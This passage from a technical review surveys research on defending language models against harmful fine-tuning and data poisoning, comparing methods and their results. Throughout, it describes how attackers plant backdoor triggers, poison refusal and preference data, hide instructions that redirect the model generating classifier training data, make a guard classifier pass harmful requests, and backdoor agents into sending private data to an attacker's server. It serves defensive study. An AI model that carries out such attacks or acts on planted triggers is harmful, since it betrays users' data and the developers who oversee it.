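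Longer training is a severe test for these defences. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes through small datasets in which 10% of the data was harmful. The averages below cover four tasks.

| Method | How it tries to protect the model | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 70.7% | 78.1% |
| Vaccine | Stabilises internal representations | 62.5% | 73.3% |
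| Booster | Weakens updates in harmful directions | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| Lisa | Alternates datasets and limits weight changes | 52.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepAlign | Constrains training on output tokens | 25.1% | 76.0% |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | Ties harmful questions to the original refusals | 5.7% | 78.2% |

Lu and colleagues argue that the older methods fail because a large network can learn the same behaviour in many ways, so blocking a few of them leaves others open. In one test, they trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to those of the safe model. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, although the distance between the weights hardly changed. They got a similar result when they limited changes to the internal representations.

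Their own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, uses a kind of safe-response pair whose label is a hidden state instead of text. Before fine-tuning, the provider gives the safe model a few harmful questions $x_k$ and records its final hidden states $h_{\text{ref}}(x_k)$, from which it would begin a refusal. During fine-tuning, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x_k)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_k)\big\|^2,$$

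where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the loss on the user's data. The main tests used $K=8$ questions and $\lambda=50$, and even a single question kept the harmful score below 10%.

This is a striking result for only eight training examples, but the test questions, while different from those eight, came from the same collection. The penalty acts directly only on the state that produces the first token of the answer, so an attacker who can force that token may still get past it.

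### Tying refusals to a secret prompt

A provider can also make a small number of refusals more effective by using the methods of a backdoor attacker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, put a secret prompt of 150 random tokens at the start of each safety example. If $D$ is the user's data, $D_s$ is the set of safety examples and $s$ is the secret prompt, the training loss is

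$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y^+)\in D_s}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid s,x).$$

When the model is in use, the provider adds $s$ to every conversation without showing it to the user. The model has learned to refuse harmful requests when $s$ is present, and it should still answer harmless ones normally.

The attacker's own data may strengthen this defence, because harmful examples without the secret prompt can teach the model to misbehave only when that prompt is absent. Similarly, training on refusals without the trigger can make a backdoor depend more closely on its trigger.

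Wang and colleagues trained two models on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples. They counted an attack as successful if the answer to a harmful question contained none of a list of refusal phrases.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 plain safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

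The secret prompt made the same number of refusal examples much more effective, and the models did about as well on general benchmarks as models trained with plain safety examples. The choice of examples may have helped, since they included one for each of the 11 categories of harm in the test. A real provider would be less sure that its examples covered every kind of harmful request.

Like P2P, the method protects only hosted models and depends on keeping the added prompt secret. An attacker who learned the prompt could upload harmful examples that contain it, so Wang and colleagues chose random tokens to make the prompt hard to guess.

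In these tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for five passes through the data. Lu and colleagues defeated several other defences by training for longer, but they did not include the secret prompt in their comparison, so it is unclear how well 11 examples would protect against an attacker who trains for longer.

### Hardening a model before release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can fine-tune it without adding any refusals or secret prompts. Several methods are meant to make the model resistant to such training in advance. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes two of them. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations to make harmful information harder to recover, and TAR trains the model to stay safe under adversarial fine-tuning.

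Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote* (2026), start from a game between a defender, who chooses the weights $\theta$, and an attacker, who chooses a way of fine-tuning them, $A$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_A\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(A(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta)\le\epsilon.$$

The first loss measures how strongly the fine-tuned model prefers harmful responses, and the second measures how much usefulness the defended model has lost. Solving this directly would require a complete fine-tuning attack for every update by the defender, which would take far too much computation.

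Sanyal and colleagues therefore replace the attack with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, whose output is a set of changes to the first network's weights. It reads the language model's internal activity on a harmful question and produces two small matrices, $U_l$ and $V_l$, for each layer $l$ that it attacks. Their product is added to the layer's weights:

$$W_l \rightarrow W_l + V_lU_l.$$

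This is the same form of change that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and inexpensive way of fine-tuning, makes to a model.

The two players use preference pairs made of a harmful question $x$, a safe response $y^+$ and a harmful response $y^-$. Let $m$ be the gap between the log-probabilities that the attacked model gives the two responses:

$$m=\log \pi_{\text{adv}}(y^+\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{adv}}(y^-\mid x).$$

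Training then alternates between two phases:

1. The defender's weights stay fixed while the hypernetwork minimises $-\log\sigma(-m)$. It learns to make changes that favour the harmful response.
2. The hypernetwork stays fixed while the defender minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$. The model learns to prefer the safe response despite the changes.

In the second phase, the defender also trains on ordinary tasks with the harmful changes removed, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original. Xhonneux and colleagues searched for harmful changes to a prompt's embeddings in much the same way. AntiDote instead searches for harmful changes to the weights, which a later fine-tuning attack would alter.

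Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20% harmful. Harmful scores for four of the models are below.

| Model | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 31.8% | 28.5% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4% | 38.6% | 32.7% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
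| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2% | 43.5% | 37.1% | 33.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

AntiDote had the lowest score on nine of the ten models, and the models it defended learned the harmless tasks about as well as the undefended ones. The conference paper does not give the number of training steps in the attack. That number is essential for judging this kind of defence, because an attacker with the weights can keep training for as long as they like.

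Booster's results show how much test conditions can matter. Its harmful score on Llama 3.1 8B was 8.8% in Sanyal and colleagues' test, but it averaged 62.3% on the same model in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Half the prompts in Sanyal and colleagues' test set were harmless, which may have roughly halved the scores, but doubling Booster's score gives 17.6%, still far below 62.3%. Lu and colleagues did not test AntiDote, so it is unclear whether it shares this weakness.

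There is also reason to expect some attacks to succeed, because the hypernetwork makes one low-rank change at a time, while a real attacker can alter all the weights over many steps. Lu and colleagues found that harmful training worked even when they confined it to a small, randomly chosen part of the space of possible changes. This suggests that many different changes can restore harmful behaviour, so a model that resists the hypernetwork's changes may still be vulnerable to others.

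### False claims paired with corrections

When poisoned data teaches a false claim, the natural safe response is a correction. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) call this approach model immunization. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers, marked each as false and paired it with a correction. They mixed these pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions with true answers, so about 5% of the examples concerned false claims.

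The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models' average score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. In addition, the researchers varied the share of false claims in the training data of Mistral 7B.

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | General knowledge (MMLU) |
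|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%, and Raza and colleagues recommend 5–10%. They hope models will learn to recognise the particular claims in the data and also how misinformation is written, including its vague appeals to experts and invented citations.

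The protection was weaker on new subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, but only 68.5% of scientific and 61.8% of political ones. The four models rejected 41.5% to 51.0% of false claims before any of this training, so much of the apparent transfer may not have come from it.

The experiment also did not include a model trained on the true answers alone, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary fine-tuning. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have received a perfect score. A model could plausibly have learned to do this, because all the claims labelled in training were false. The TruthfulQA and MMLU results are evidence against a model rejecting everything, but neither test measures how often it rejects true statements written in the style of the false ones.

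### Testing what a model does with false information

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons with models that can act through software tools. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests, paired with refusals, and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. Control models received the same amount of training on genuine notices only.

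The researchers then tested the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. In one version of the test, the model first rated how credible the message was. The figures are averages of three training runs, except those for the untrained models.

| Model and test | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, control | Harmful actions, trained to refuse | Correct actions on genuine requests, trained to refuse |
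|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

Training only on genuine notices made the models more likely to obey false ones. Adding the refusals more than reversed this, and the effect carried over from generated notices to real attacks. The effect was much weaker when the models did not rate the message first, and Llama's result without a rating varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. The training that protected Gemma in the rating-first test also made it refuse some genuine requests.

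Kanaan and colleagues also found that recognising a false message does not reliably stop a model from acting on it. Five untrained models acted harmfully on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. Bianchi and colleagues had seen a similar gap in text, where models disagreed with a hateful statement when asked for their opinion but argued for it when told to. The share of false claims a model rejects, which Raza and colleagues measured, may therefore overstate how safely the model behaves.

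Neither study tested resistance to later data poisoning. Both showed false information to a model that had already been trained, which is closer to testing attacks on a model in use. To test poisoning, researchers would have to train a model on corrections, then on unlabelled false claims, and compare it with a model trained only on the false claims.

Earlier results give mixed guidance on what they would find. The false facts that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, but in the study of poisoned web comments, clean fine-tuning removed most of the company preference. The poison of Hu and colleagues lasted best when written as statements of fact, so corrections in question-and-answer form may work poorly against false claims that a model reads in ordinary documents.

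A collection of false claims is itself dangerous training material. Raza and colleagues warn that without clear labels "immunization becomes poison", and they recommend storing the claims separately and recording each one's source.

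## When the safety examples themselves are poisoned

Safe-response data is an attractive target because it normally contains harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer therefore can't find the poison by searching for harmful prompts. The attacker only has to change the answer or the label.

Outsiders supply much of this data. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Some developers also turn real users' attacks into training examples. The datasets are too large to check closely by hand. For example, the public collection BeaverTails has 333,963 question-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe, according to *Representation Noising* (2024).

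False labels are hard to notice because labels given in good faith are often wrong too. *Negating Negatives* (2024) describes preference data in which the preferred answer is toxic, or more harmful than the rejected one. Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's public harmlessness data. A reward model trained on the unpoisoned pairs agreed with only 73% of the test labels. After they poisoned 10% of the pairs, agreement on prompts without the trigger was still 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

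### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusals used for SFT, which produced an attack success rate above 90%. DPO on clean data then reduced the rate to nearly zero.

The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B when the preference data was also poisoned. The percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, so the table also gives approximate numbers of examples, assuming the researchers used all 42,500 preference pairs.

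| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Total poisoned | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 448 | 100% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (850) | 850 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare attacks with the same total percentage of poisoned data and conclude that dividing the poison between the stages works better. The divided attack also used about 190 fewer poisoned examples than the one that poisoned 1.5% of the pairs, which strengthens their conclusion. A developer who tested each dataset separately would underestimate the danger, an error the researchers call the "single-attacker illusion".

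The effect was even clearer with reinforcement learning from a reward model. Poisoned refusals alone had almost no effect on the final model, and neither did poisoning 5% of the reward model's data. Combining the two revived the backdoor in the larger models, though Qwen3 1.7B resisted even when 10% of the reward data was poisoned.

These results depend on the same attacker, or at least the same trigger, reaching both datasets. When two attackers used different triggers on Llama 3 8B, the attacker who poisoned the SFT data gained little. A clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger, where lower scores mean more harmful answers.

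A clean training stage between poisoned ones can also interrupt the attack. When clean DPO came between poisoned SFT and reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor mostly did not return. Poison in the DPO data was more likely to last. A developer who can inspect only one dataset closely should therefore probably choose the preference pairs, although their noisy labels make them harder to check than refusals.

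### Poisoned safety classifiers

Some developers use a safety classifier to block harmful requests before they reach the model. The classifier also trains on adversarial inputs, but each is labeled "unsafe" instead of being paired with a refusal. In a method from *Rapid Response* (2024), a language model writes variations on each newly reported jailbreak, and the developer adds them to the classifier's training data. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says this method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% in a test.

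Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* how an attacker could exploit the process. Their attacker could submit jailbreaks but couldn't change the harmless examples or choose labels. Each poisoned report contained a real jailbreak and hidden instructions for the language model that writes the variations. The model then wrote the examples the attacker wanted, and the system automatically labelled them "unsafe".

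The classifier, Llama Guard 4, was trained on 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 ordinary user messages. Each report led to about 3.3 training examples, so 18 poisoned reports were enough to poison 1% of the data.

One version of the attack made the classifier block harmless messages. When the poison was multiple-choice questions, the classifier blocked all the harmless multiple-choice questions in the test. Poison about professional law made it block 98% of harmless questions on that subject. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. A developer who checked only the overall false-alarm rate might miss such a narrow failure.

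The other version made the classifier miss harmful requests. With 1% poison, the classifier passed 96% of them when a phrase about an AI image generator was added. A phrase about a different AI tool, which never appeared in the poison, made it pass 98%.

### Why leaving something out can plant a backdoor

In the second attack, the attacker takes harmless messages about some concept, removes the concept, and gets the remaining text into the "unsafe" class. Both classes then contain similar messages, but the concept appears only in the safe ones. The classifier learns to treat the concept as a sign of safety, even in a harmful request.

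The earlier toy model can show how this happens. Let the classifier call a message safe with probability $p = \sigma(w\cdot h)$. Suppose that a safe message has the representation $u+c$, where $c$ stands for the concept and $u$ for everything else, and that its poisoned counterpart has only $u$. With learning rate $\eta$, the two examples change the weights by

$$+\eta\,\big[1-p(u+c)\big]\,(u+c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\eta\,p(u)\,u.$$

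Once the pushes along $u$ cancel, only the push along $c$ is left, and it raises $w\cdot c$. A harmful request with a score of −3 has a 5% chance of passing. If training has raised $w\cdot c$ to 6, adding the concept to that request raises its score to 3 and its chance of passing to 95%.

This account depends on safe training examples that contain the concept, but the attack also worked when there were very few. At most three training conversations mentioned Harry Potter, yet adding a sentence full of Harry Potter characters made the classifier pass 87% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned classifier. Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier also relies on pretraining, where it has mostly seen such concepts in harmless text.

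### What this means for a model's own refusals

The model may still refuse a request that gets past the classifier, so the 96% is not the share of harmful requests that would receive harmful answers. The attack removes one layer of protection, which matters most when the attacker also has a jailbreak that works on the model.

Poisoning can also make language models refuse harmless questions, a close parallel to blocking harmless messages. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) added refusals of harmless questions about chosen groups, such as men, lawyers or supporters of the Democratic Party, to the training data. They also added ordinary answers to the same questions about other groups, so that the model would learn to refuse based on the group rather than the question. With 2% poison, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of questions about the target group.

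With more poison, four older models refused 88–91% of questions about the targets on average, but only about 2% of unrelated ones. Someone reading the poisoned examples might mistake them for ordinary over-refusal. A developer could test for the poisoning by asking the same question about different groups, a comparison that ordinary safety tests may not include.

It is less clear whether omitting a concept from training examples can make a model comply with harmful requests. The fish recipes that accidentally created a trigger in GPT-4o show that a language model can also learn whatever separates good examples from bad ones. But a classifier only has to choose between two labels, while a chatbot has to write a harmful answer that its earlier training discourages. Researchers could test the idea directly by training a chatbot to refuse harmless messages with the concept removed, then adding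 the concept to harmful requests.

### Independent labels

In the data that Rando and Tramèr used, the same annotator chose the prompt and ranked the answers, so a dishonest annotator could both add the trigger and choose the false label. They suggest giving these jobs to different people but did not test this.

This could turn an attack into a defence. Suppose one annotator in ten is dishonest and the developer randomly assigns prompts to annotators for ranking. Honest annotators would then rank about nine in ten of the attacker's triggered prompts. Their correct labels would turn those prompts into safe-response pairs containing the real trigger, which a defender usually can't write. The protection would be weaker if dishonest annotators could choose which prompts to rank.

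Independent labelling should also help against the classifier attacks, because those attacks put harmless text in the "unsafe" class. Huang and colleagues propose filtering the generated examples, but warn that a strict filter could remove useful variety. The only filter they tested, on the incoming reports, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 poisoned reports, or about a fifth of the 900 in the experiment, to get 18 through.

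In another test, a model trained to resist prompt injection wrote the variations, and false alarms on professional law fell from 98% to zero. But the attacker's hidden instructions were fixed in advance, and Huang and colleagues expect an adaptive attacker to do better.

### Inspecting a sample and looking for shared features

Poisoned refusals should be fairly easy to find in a dataset that is supposed to contain only refusals, since a developer can search for answers that comply. Poisoned preference pairs are harder to find. If 1% of pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned pair. But it would contain only about three on average, and a reward model with 73% accuracy would also flag roughly 80 honest pairs as mislabeled.

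Checking groups of pairs gives a much stronger signal. Suppose 20 pairs contain the same unusual phrase. If no one has tampered with their labels, the reward model's preference should differ from the label on about five pairs, but if someone has flipped every label, it should differ on about 15. Without tampering, 15 or more mismatches would occur in only about one in 100,000 such groups. A developer who checked a million phrases would still get some false alarms, but few enough to read by hand.

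The reward model may have learned the trigger from the same data, so the developer should delete the phrase before scoring each pair and use the model to score only pairs it was not trained on. This calculation assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, and tests on real data would be needed to confirm that triggers stand out this clearly.

A list of phrases won't reveal a trigger based on style or meaning. *SAFER* (2025) instead examines features inside a reward model to find suspect preference labels, which might help with such triggers. The omission attack is harder to detect this way because the poisoned examples share the absence of a concept. Checking whether the text in the "unsafe" class is really harmful would be more useful.

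General quality filters may also miss poison. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) notes that some harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety and are harder for moderation tools to identify than openly harmful ones.

### Trusted examples and records of origin

A developer can keep a small set of examples that trusted staff have inspected and no contractor can change. Defences applied to a finished model use such sets to detect poison or restore good behaviour, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). MB-Defense, for instance, needed only 128 clean examples to repair a model. Simply testing a model on the trusted set won't expose a backdoor unless the set contains the trigger.

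The trusted examples could instead form a final round of preference training. DPO on clean data worked well for Sanderson and colleagues, but they used a large dataset, and a few hundred pairs might have much less effect. Secrecy also matters, because an attacker who knew which examples were in the trusted set could design poison that training on them would not correct.

Records of where each example came from are useful once someone finds a bad one, because the developer can then remove everything from the same source. They also let the developer limit how many examples any one person contributes. That limit should be a number rather than a percentage. The successful two-stage attack used 23 poisoned refusals, so even a limit of 1% of the refusals, or 45 examples, would be too generous. Records can't show that a contributor is honest, and someone who submits jailbreaks anonymously can open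 several accounts.

### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer who can't identify the poison can try to limit its influence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do this for a simplified model whose preferences depend linearly on fixed features $\psi$ of a prompt and its response. Flipping the label of pair $i$ then changes its gradient by an amount of size

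$$s_i = \beta\,\big\|\psi(x_i,y_i^+)-\psi(x_i,y_i^-)\big\|,$$

which the developer can calculate before training without knowing whether the label is false. If the attacker can flip at most $K$ labels, the developer removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any such attack can move the model away from one trained on clean data. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

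The proof covers attackers who flip labels but leave prompts unchanged, so it excludes backdoors that add a trigger. The method also removes few flipped labels if the attacker chooses pairs at random. With 425 flips among 42,500 pairs, removing the 425 highest-scoring pairs would remove only about four flips on average.

Removing these pairs would limit the damage if their labels are false, but it could also weaken safety training. Their two responses differ the most, and Razin and colleagues found that preference training can reduce refusals when the responses are too similar, so the developer would be discarding some of the most useful safety examples.

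## Costs, rival defences and current practice

Training a model on adversarial inputs paired with safe responses can make it refuse harmless requests or lose some of its abilities, and finding good adversarial inputs can take a lot of computation. Other defences also have drawbacks. Some rewrite or filter the training data, while others alter the finished model or limit what it can do.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

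When a model refuses more after fine-tuning, the refusals in its training data are not always the cause. Souly and colleagues compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with two versions fine-tuned on 1,000 examples each, using tests of 100 questions.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
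| Everyday physical reasoning, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless questions that sound harmful, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The 100 refusals in the poisoned dataset may not explain the last figure, because that dataset also contained 100 harmful answers, while the unpoisoned one apparently contained neither. The gap between 29% and 39% could also be due to chance. With 100 questions, two equally cautious models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. To isolate the effect of the refusals, the researchers would need to train another model on the same refusals without the harmful answers.

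The larger rise, from 6% to 29%, apparently came from harmless instructions alone. These instructions also damaged the model's abilities more than the poisoned dataset did, perhaps because the poisoned dataset was more varied. Both fine-tuned models scored lower partly because they had trouble answering multiple-choice questions with just a letter. A developer who tests a model only before and after fine-tuning could therefore blame the safety data for damage that the rest of the data caused.

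Training Mistral 7B with the 5% share of corrected false claims that Raza and colleagues recommend lowered its general knowledge score by only half a point.

Over-refusal varies more, even between tests of the same model. The Gemma model that Kanaan and colleagues trained to refuse false notices handled almost all genuine requests correctly, but noticeably fewer when it had to rate each message's credibility first. A developer who tested only one of these formats could badly misjudge how often the model over-refuses.

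### Training time

Training on ready-made pairs takes little extra compute. Adding 1,000 pairs to 20,000 ordinary examples of similar length makes each pass through the data about 5% longer. Searching for adversarial inputs usually takes much more compute, particularly if the search has to produce real text.

*Lethe*, a paper by Chen, Sun and colleagues from the 2026 USENIX Security conference, timed several defences on Llama 2 7B. BEEAR, which searches a model's hidden states, took 18 to 32 minutes, compared with 153 to 227 minutes for fine-tuning on clean data. P2P also requires slightly more computation whenever someone uses the model, because every input has to include the defensive trigger.

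### Rewriting the training data

A developer can try to remove poison before training by having a language model rewrite every example. Halloran and Bhatt developed a version called open-book benign rewriting (OBBR), which they describe in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026). For each training example $x$, OBBR finds the most similar examples $b_1,\dots,b_k$ in a trusted collection. The rewriting model then receives these, along with safety instructions $s$, and produces a new example:

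$$\hat{x} \sim \pi_R(\cdot \mid s, b_1, \dots, b_k, x).$$

The trusted examples show the rewriter what safe text on the same subject looks like. Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding them makes a benign result more likely, but their theorem doesn't quantify the increase.

The method was tested on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of backdoor. An attack succeeded if a prompt with the trigger produced a jailbroken response. The table gives the average success rate and the total time for one of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The time includes rewriting, training and answering the test prompts.

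| Defence | Attack success | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.68 |
| OBBR | 30.7% | 6.48 |
| Rewriting without trusted examples | 40.2% | 5.34 |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.67 |
| CROW, which trains the model's layers to behave more consistently | 68.6% | 9.15 |

OBBR was the most effective defence on average, but almost a third of the attacks still worked, including 44.6% of those on Llama 3.1 8B. Rewriting the data added only modest time, partly because it was done once while the models trained for five passes. A single training pass would take about 0.9 minutes and rewriting took 1.1, so rewriting could more than double the time needed for a short training run. Rewriting a pretraining dataset would take a great deal of compute.

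OBBR did little harm to clean data. Halloran and Bhatt used it to rewrite LIMA, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, and fine-tuned the same four models on the result. The models' average scores on seven benchmarks were the same as with the original data or up to 2.4 points higher.

Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. The researchers recreated a dataset from Bowen and colleagues in which 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful. After training on it, the four models scored 57% to 76% on a test of compliance with harmful requests, compared with 26% to 35% when OBBR had rewritten the data. The two Llama models had scored below 3% before this training, so rewriting still left much of the damage in place.

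If the rewriter corrects a harmful answer but leaves the trigger in place, the resulting training example pairs the attacker's real trigger with a safe response, without anyone having to find the trigger. But an attacker could design poison to survive rewriting, which the main experiments did not test. For example, the poison could contain hidden instructions for the rewriter. The poisoned jailbreak reports of Huang and colleagues contained hidden instructions, and the language model processing the reports followed them. A false claim in neutral prose might also survive, because its wording would not look harmful.

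### Filtering out poisoned examples

Filtering removes suspicious examples instead of changing them. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues studied an attacker inside an AI company who wants a model to favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The training was officially meant to make Gemma 3 12B more concise.

In the fine-tuning attack, the researchers told a model to love the target, had it write 10,000 short answers, and removed any that mentioned the target openly. Training on the remaining answers still passed on the preference. In the reinforcement learning attack, a quarter of the prompts encouraged the model to discuss the target, and the attacker's grading model rewarded answers that praised the target.

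The table shows how much of the poisoned data each filter caught. One filter looked for unusually frequent words, and another compared the meaning of each example with clean data.

| Filter | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Reinforcement learning, turkeys | Reinforcement learning, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 4% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
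| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% | 11% |
| Meaning | 16% | 7% | 68% | 6% |

The filters did well only in the third column, probably because turkeys rarely come up in ordinary data. Filtering weakened the reinforcement learning attack for the UK, but removing data at random helped about as much. Filtering did not weaken the fine-tuning attacks. The conditions were hard for a filter because an insider had poisoned every example in the fine-tuning data. An outside attacker would usually control far less of the data.

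Filters can also remove the defender's own safety data. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, each set to flag 10% of unpoisoned examples, on an unpoisoned set of harmful requests meant for teaching refusals. The word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% of these requests, and the filter based on meaning flagged 13.6%. A developer could avoid this by filtering the ordinary data first and adding the safe-response pairs afterwards, but the filter would then miss any poison hidden among the pairs.

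Ready-made safety classifiers, often called guardrail models, did little better on training data for agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use websites and customer-service tools. They poisoned some of the recorded demonstrations so that a trigger made the agent send private information to an attacker's server. In the customer-service test, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the data.

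None of the four guardrail models caught more than 7.8% of the directly poisoned examples. The action in those examples was a call to an outside service, which can be legitimate. The guardrail model with the highest detection rate also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service examples, because they contained addresses and credit card numbers.

The researchers also tried an indirect attack, hiding instructions in web pages while a larger model recorded demonstrations for a smaller one. The hidden instructions remained in the data. One guardrail model, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones, but about 380 would still get through. In the direct attack on web agents, 225 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to begin working, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%.

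Filters that look for strange text may also miss the most effective triggers. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger that resembled a list of random identification codes worked 8.4% of the time, while one written in natural language worked 98.2% of the time.

### Merging with a clean model

Lethe is a method for someone who gave a clean model and dataset to an outside company for fine-tuning and suspects that the company planted a backdoor. The defender fine-tunes the original model on about 10% of the clean data and blends the result with the suspect model. In the simplest kind of blending, the new weights are a weighted average:

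$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}.$$

Lethe normally follows a curve between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The toy model from earlier sections shows why averaging might work. Suppose the ordinary part of a prompt adds 4 to the safety score in both models, while the trigger adds −6 in the suspect model and nothing in the clean one. The suspect model's score is −2, which gives a 12% chance of a safe response. Averaging the weights equally halves the trigger's effect but leaves the ordinary part unchanged, so the score rises to 1 and the chance of a safe response to 73%. A trigger worth −12 would bring the averaged score back to −2. Real networks are not linear in their weights, but the example suggests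 that a strong enough backdoor could survive averaging.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on attacks that poisoned the data and on others that edited the weights directly. One attack, a two-word backdoor from Huang and colleagues, made Llama 2 7B misidentify the emotion in a message. It succeeded every time, both before any repair and after fine-tuning on clean data. BEEAR reduced the success rate to 83.4%, merging alone to 12.9%, and merging combined with dictionary definitions to 3.1%. Clean accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.0%.

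Lethe was less effective against a backdoor spread over several turns of a conversation, which still worked 16% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In another test of that model, Lethe removed a backdoor that had worked only 5% of the time, but it also lowered the quality score on clean conversations from 93% to 79%. Lethe took 19 to 34 minutes to apply, about as long as BEEAR.

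Unlike the methods that plant defensive triggers, Lethe has been tested against two attacks designed to defeat it. In one, the attacker also trained a clean model and subtracted its influence from the poisoned one in advance. In the other, the attacker put the trigger into the dictionary definitions. Chen and colleagues found that, after the repair, these attacks succeeded 15.3% and 13.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the original attack.

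The method needs an original model that the defender can trust. If the poison entered during pretraining, both models would contain the backdoor, and averaging them would probably not remove it. The defender also needs clean data, although examples written by GPT-5 worked fairly well as a substitute, giving an attack success rate of 6.7% and clean accuracy of 86.2%.

### Defending agents that are already poisoned

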